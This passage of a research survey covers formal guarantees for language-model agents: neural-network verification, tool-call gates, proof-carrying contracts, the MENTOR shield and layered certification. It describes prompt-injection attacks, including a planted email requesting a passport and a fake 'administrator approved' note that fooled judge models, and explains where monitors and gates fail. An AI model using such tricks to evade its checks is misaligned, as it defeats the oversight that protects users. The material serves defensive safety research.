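A test score also measures an agent's current ability, not how well its descendants will perform. Suppose agent A scores 50% and its best descendant will score 52%, while agent B scores 45% and its best descendant will score 60%. Choosing by score favours A. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of mismatch between agents' benchmark scores and their potential for self-improvement. Its system instead estimates the value of an agent's whole line of descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as an approximation to the Gödel machine. The original Gödel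 machine gets the same information from its target theorem, because the utility of a rewrite includes everything that follows from it. An estimate based on the descendants seen so far gives no such guarantee about later ones.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has fixed rules for selecting agents and maintaining its archive, so a designer could add a proof requirement to them, as in Amin's gate. Some other systems have no such fixed part. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* notes that Gödel Agent (2025) and Hyperagents (2026) can edit their own self-modification procedure. Live-SWE-Agent, which the survey also covers, rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. Tests before deployment cover only the version that starts the task, and a proof about that version would have to cover every tool it might write.

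## Which guarantees are available for agents built on language models?

A language model is a neural network, and for some neural networks researchers can prove how the output behaves for every input in a given range. They compare their proof tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, which are still far from covering an agent.

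### Proofs about the network itself

In each test, a tool receives a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. It has to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set, or find an input for which it does not. Many tests concern local robustness. For example, if a classifier labels a photo as a cat, the tool has to prove that the label stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than a small amount.

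No tool could try every such photo, so the best ones compute bounds. They use the range of each input to work out limits on the first layer's outputs, use those to limit the second layer's outputs, and continue to the last layer. These limits can be too loose. Suppose a network takes a number x between 0 and 1, computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x), and outputs a − b. The output is always 0, but knowing only that a and b each lie between 0 and 1 shows only that the output lies between −1 and 1. Splitting the inputs at 0.5 and bounding each half separately narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5. The leading tools use better bounds, which record how a and b depend on x, and split the cases that remain undecided.

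These methods can work on large networks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Transformers, the type of network used in language models, can be harder to verify. One benchmark uses two small image transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 properties within the limit of 100 seconds per property. A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. But ACT gave wrong answers on some other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark's creators warn that it may not expose false proofs, because they removed most cases with known counterexamples.

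The competition also tests invariants like the corridor robot's. For control systems with two to six state variables, the tools had to prove or refute that a small network marks out a set of safe states that the system never leaves. The three best tools each proved six of the 12 cases and refuted the other six. The tests closest to language used sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The two best tools settled all 1,080 properties tested on these classifiers, finding counterexamples to 662. None of the benchmarks involved a language-model agent.

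Faster tools alone would not close this gap. Robustness concerns a single output for inputs close to a known example, but an agent reads text nobody has seen before, and the important requirements concern the effects of a whole sequence of actions. For example, "Never email personal data to a stranger" does not translate into a range of input values and a condition on one output.

Most current work therefore leaves the model unverified and proves properties of a gate, a program that checks each tool call (such as a call to send an email) before it is executed. As with the filters and shields described earlier, the proof does not depend on how the model produced the call.

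### A gate for emails and payments

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which requirements such a gate can enforce. The main example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules:

- It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient never exceed a fixed cap in a day.
- After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing more.

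The gate can allow a call, block it or replace it with another. It has to do this before the call takes effect, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. It has a record of which calls have already taken effect. For now, Ray assumes that it also gets correct answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contains personal data.

Ray wants the gate to be sound and transparent. A sound gate ensures that the calls that take effect never break the rule, whatever the model proposes. A transparent gate changes nothing if the model's own proposals would never break the rule. Ray proved that a gate can be both if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to track which sequences of calls are still acceptable. (The rule must also permit at least one sequence.)

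If the rule meets these conditions, the gate can track the calls made so far and block a new call exactly when it would complete a bad prefix. If the rule is not a safety property, there is some forbidden infinite sequence whose every finite prefix could also begin a compliant run. A transparent gate must allow every call in that sequence, so it cannot prevent the forbidden sequence.

The daily cap is easy to enforce. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and gets the date from a trusted clock. If the cap is €1,000 and the assistant has already sent someone €700 today, the gate allows another €300 but blocks €400.

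No gate of this kind can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Once the payment has gone through, the gate can't reverse it or make the model send the confirmation. If the gate blocks the payment, it interferes with a model that would have sent the confirmation. An edit automaton could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived, but Ray's gate has to decide on each call as it comes.

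Designers also want to find mistakes in the rules, such as a rule that can never block anything. Ray proved that no program can detect every such rule if rules can use two counters that go up and down and can test whether each counter is zero. A program can always detect one if totals only grow and each rule compares a total only with a fixed number, as the daily cap does. The rule about revoked access is also simple enough to check.

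### When the judge can be wrong

No exact test can determine whether an email contains personal data, so the gate has to rely on a judge, usually another language model, to score each email. The gate blocks emails that score above a threshold. The judge can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but blocks more harmless emails. For any given miss rate, the information available to the judge limits how low its false-alarm rate can be. Ray points out that combining judges or adding checks cannot improve on this limit if they all use the same information.

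The chance of missing at least one violation also grows over a run. If a judge misses 5% of violations, independently of each other, and a model under attack proposes 20 violations, there is about a 64% chance that at least one gets through.

A designer can apply the conformal method described earlier to a set of known violations to choose the threshold, but the only gate that meets the target may be one that blocks everything.

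Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The instructions included 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals. Given a random one of each, the judges scored the attacker's goal higher 66% to 86% of the time, depending on the judge, and larger models were not consistently better. To keep the miss rate at or below 5%, the method set every judge's threshold to block everything.

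The small sample is enough to explain that result. Each calibration used about half of the 35 attacker goals, and with 18 examples the standard method can't certify a miss rate below 1 in 19, or about 5.3%, even for a perfect judge. The results at the 10% target are more informative: Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, missed only 1% of the attacker goals but blocked 78% of the harmless requests. The judges saw only the bare instructions, and a judge that saw the whole conversation might do better.

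An attacker can also target the judge. Ray added a 16-token note claiming that an administrator had approved the request in advance. At a fixed threshold, the note raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. A threshold chosen using examples without such attacks gives no guarantee against them.

### A proof with every call

Even with a perfect judge, the designer of a gate has to turn each requirement into a rule that a program can apply immediately. For a self-driving car, it is easy to define a crash but hard to list every situation in which braking or steering could lead to one. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives this work to the agent. The people involved write down what must always be true, and the agent has to attach to every tool call a proof that the call will keep it true. A program called the Airlock works out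 what the agent has to prove, checks the proof in Lean, and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange three nights away and a visa. The contract has three clauses:

- The agent commits at most €2,000, including fees.
- It sends the family's passport only to the designated consulate.
- It books only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

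The Airlock also holds €300 in escrow, separate from the travel budget. The agency receives this money once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa. The family gets it back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. That hotel has no recorded rating, so the agent can't prove that the booking satisfies the contract, and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5. Asking again doesn't help, because the Airlock keeps the first answer. The agent then finds a hotel rated 8 and books it for €900. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock rejects the call to send it. The Airlock can reject both calls without detecting the commission or recognising the email as an attack.

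The agent may not know the exact state of the world, so its proof has to cover every state s that matches what it can see and satisfies the clauses. It must prove that

- the tool's model covers the call in state s, and
- every state s′ that the model allows during or after the call satisfies the clauses.

Without the first condition, a call for which the model lists no possible results would pass, because "every possible result is acceptable" is automatically true when there are no results.

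Suppose that after the €900 booking the agent wants to book a second hotel for at most *a* euros. To satisfy the budget clause, it must prove that 900 + *a* ≤ 2,000. It can do so for any limit up to €1,100, but at €1,101 the statement is false, so no proof exists.

Prices and bookings can change while the agent is writing its proof, so the Airlock runs its own short control steps in the meantime. The proof must still be valid after a stated number of these steps, and it expires if checking takes longer.

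The paper's first guarantee, called commitment, is that once the contract starts, its clauses hold at every instant up to and including the moment it closes, or indefinitely if it never closes. Under the assumptions listed below, this guarantee holds for any sequence of requests and attempted proofs. The clauses are an invariant that the Airlock's control steps and every call with an accepted proof preserve.

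### Does completion mean that the job gets done?

The second guarantee, completion, applies to contracts in a standard form, which includes the travel contract. Such a contract ends in at most one of three ways:

- It is void if the conditions for starting did not hold. The agent then never makes a call.
- It is settled if the agreed settlement procedure ran, starting from a state in which the goal held.
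- It is terminated if the agreed termination procedure ran, after a control step found a reason to terminate.

"At most one" still allows a contract that never ends. A further theorem guarantees that if a contract has a deadline and starts, either settlement or termination will have begun by the deadline. The Airlock ensures this by terminating the contract while there is still enough time, much as the corridor robot's filter turns the robot back while it can still get home.

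So completion does not mean that the job gets done. Ciliberto and colleagues state that their guarantees are safety properties and don't ensure that a waiting request ever runs or that a settlement succeeds. An agent that does nothing for 30 days satisfies every clause of the travel contract. The theorem guarantees the family that the agency can't collect the €300 without achieving the goal.

An agent can also make the goal unreachable without breaking the contract. If it spends €900 on the first night and €1,100 on the second, nothing is left for the third, so the contract terminates after 30 days. The family gets its €300 back but has committed €2,000 to an incomplete trip.

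The family could prevent this with another clause, such as always keeping €300 in reserve for each night not yet booked. The agent could then spend at most €800 on the second night. Like the corridor robot's battery reserve, this clause depends on an assumption about the world, in this case that a suitable room will still be available for €300. Even if one is available, nothing forces the agent to book it.

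### What the parties still have to trust

The guarantees hold for any agent, including a malicious one, but they depend on seven assumptions about everything else:

- The proof checker accepts only statements that are true under its logic.
- The tools' models include everything that can happen during a call. If a booking site can add a fee that its model leaves out, the family may pay more than €2,000.
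- The Airlock's control routine starts the contract only when the clauses hold, and preserves them between calls.
- The Airlock runs as specified, so that the call it carries out is the one in the proof.
- Its records describe the world correctly. A recorded booking, for example, corresponds to a real one.
- The clauses are strong enough to provide the protection that the parties want.
- The agent has no way to act except through the Airlock.

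These assumptions make explicit much of what lies between a model's output and its effect on the world. Designers can prove some of them, such as the one about the control routine, once for each contract. Others depend on outside companies, such as a payment provider that has to respect the limit on each payment.

The hardest assumption to check may be that the clauses provide the protection people want. A contract might require a flight and a hotel but forget to require that their dates match. The travel contract also relies on an AI judge. A fixed model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels, and the parties agree in advance to accept its answers. The proof shows that the hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7, but a hotel could write its description to win a high rating.

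Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean but have not yet evaluated the system in practice. They want to know whether agents can find the proofs in time, what resources this takes, and whether the contracts capture what people intend. Proofs about small programs now take few resources, so proving the arithmetic in the travel contract should be practical, but proofs about complicated tools with many hidden states may not be.

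### A shield that also asks for progress

When Ray's gate or the Airlock rejects a call, the agent has to work out its next step by itself. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that also suggests a next step. It adapts the earlier STARs method to agents built on language models. STARs raised the probability of actions that an agent kept putting off.

MENTOR starts from a manual written for people, such as a company's travel rules. One language model translates the manual into temporal logic and constraints on the details of each tool call. A second writes test cases, and a third resolves disagreements between them. As with earlier shields, an algorithm then solves a game, here against the tools' possible responses. At each point in the game, it marks the calls that would break a rule or make a violation unavoidable, and the calls that would make progress on an unfinished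 duty. All of this happens offline, once for each manual.

In one example, the manual requires employees to check the distance before they book, bans flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. A user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago. The agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, so the shield blocks the call and returns a message to check it first. The distance is 700 km, which permits a flight, but the shield blocks business class because the trip is not urgent. The agent then books an economy seat.

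"The trip is eventually booked" is a liveness property. MENTOR enforces a related safety property, that the agent never declares the task finished while the booking is outstanding. An agent could satisfy this by never declaring the task finished, so MENTOR stops enforcing the property after a set number of calls and lets the agent stop. Until then, it reminds the agent of its unfinished duties. With open models, it can also adjust token probabilities to make forbidden calls less likely and useful ones more likely.

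Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. MENTOR's text feedback raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23% to 26% on retail tasks, which could be chance. On another set of tasks, the open model Gemma 4 achieved 51% alone, between 28% and 62% with three other guards, and 72% with MENTOR. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both scored below 72% on those tasks without a shield.

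Even the highest of these figures leaves more than a quarter of the tasks with at least one failed run. The checks are exact only relative to the translated rules and to a second language model, the labeler, which turns requests and tool outputs into facts for the shield. Both the rules and the labeler's output can be wrong. The translated rules are tested but not proved to match the manual, and compliance fell when weaker models did the translating. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. MENTOR also does not check what the agent writes to the user.

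### Before the plan, before the action and during it

Some requirements depend on facts that nobody knows when the agent makes its plan. In the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) distinguish three times at which a system can certify that an action is safe. Their example is a care robot that must visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents, bring them water if they need it, and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

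| When | What the system can certify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before it observes the world | The plan fits the request, the rules and ethical limits | It rejects a plan that leaves out the water or enters a room during a rest period |
| After it has estimated the state of the world, but before it acts | Conditions are among those for which the robot has approval | It cancels the visit to Room 15 because of a clinical procedure, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor |
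| Only while it acts | The robot's movements are physically safe | It stops when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm as it hands over the water |

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that no single check can certify all three. They concede that one program could contain all the checks, but argue that it would still have the same three stages.

Their argument works for facts that no one can know in advance, such as whether a resident is in the corridor right now. But a designer can prove something before a fact is known if the proof covers every value the fact could have. The corridor robot's battery proof, for example, covers up to two blocks that haven't happened yet. Later checks are needed when the designer doesn't know such a limit, or when allowing for every possibility would leave the agent unable to do anything useful.

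The guarantees in this architecture are probabilities. Each layer relies on the one before it, so the chance that the whole system is safe is the product of the chances that the first layer works, that the second works given that the first did, and that the third works given that both did. If each of these is 95%, the result is about 86%. If the designer knows only that each layer works 95% of the time overall, the chance that all three work is still at least 85%, because the chance that at least one fails is at most 5% + 5% + 5% = 15%.

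Nobody yet has a good way to estimate these probabilities for language-model agents. Each step in a run depends on earlier ones, so the steps are not independent samples. If several layers use the same language model, one mistake can make them fail together. Somebody also has to measure all the probabilities again whenever the developer updates the model.

### Training, gates and unfinished tasks

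All these proposals put the guarantee outside the model. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that training can make an agent more likely to keep an agreement but can't guarantee that it will. A family that hires an agency's agent also can't inspect how the agency trained it. Bensalem and colleagues think training can complement separately certified layers by helping a system handle language and perception, but they doubt it can replace them.

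The best argument for training is that a gate can only block an agent's actions, and whether the agent then finishes its task depends on how it reacts. Ray measured this by running a small open model on AgentDojo 949 times without a gate and 949 times with each of two gates.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | – | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 3.2% | 12% | 24.3% |
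| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 0.4% | 78% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge's gate stopped most attacks, but it blocked nearly four in five calls, and the agent completed fewer tasks. The larger judge's gate interfered little with the agent's work, but its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

The gates also changed what the agent tried next. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the stricter gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 5 succeeded only with it. The other gate stopped 29, but another 22 succeeded only with it. Ray therefore concludes that a designer can't predict a gate's effect just by testing its judge on recorded calls.

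Dantas and colleagues call the loss of useful work the "verifier tax". In one study they reviewed, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding comes from a single, unreplicated study.

The loss in task success varies by design. Bensalem and colleagues cite VeriGuard, a system that stopped nearly all attacks without a large loss in task success, though they say there is no theory of this trade-off for their own architecture. MENTOR increased the number of tasks that agents completed correctly, probably in part because it gives blocked agents alternatives. Agents with the other guards often repeated the same blocked call. Ray's agent was a weak model that failed about three-quarters of its tasks even without a gate, so its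 losses may not carry over to stronger models.

The best way to guide an agent also depends on the tasks. On the airline and retail benchmark, MENTOR's text feedback sometimes failed to help the open model Llama 3.1. The model improved more when the shield also changed its token probabilities. On another benchmark, text feedback alone worked better, raising the model's success rate from 0% to 76% on banking tasks and from 0% to 85% on healthcare tasks.

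If the seven assumptions hold, the travel contract would keep even a badly trained agent within the €2,000 budget, but the family would still need a capable agent to book three nights and get a visa.
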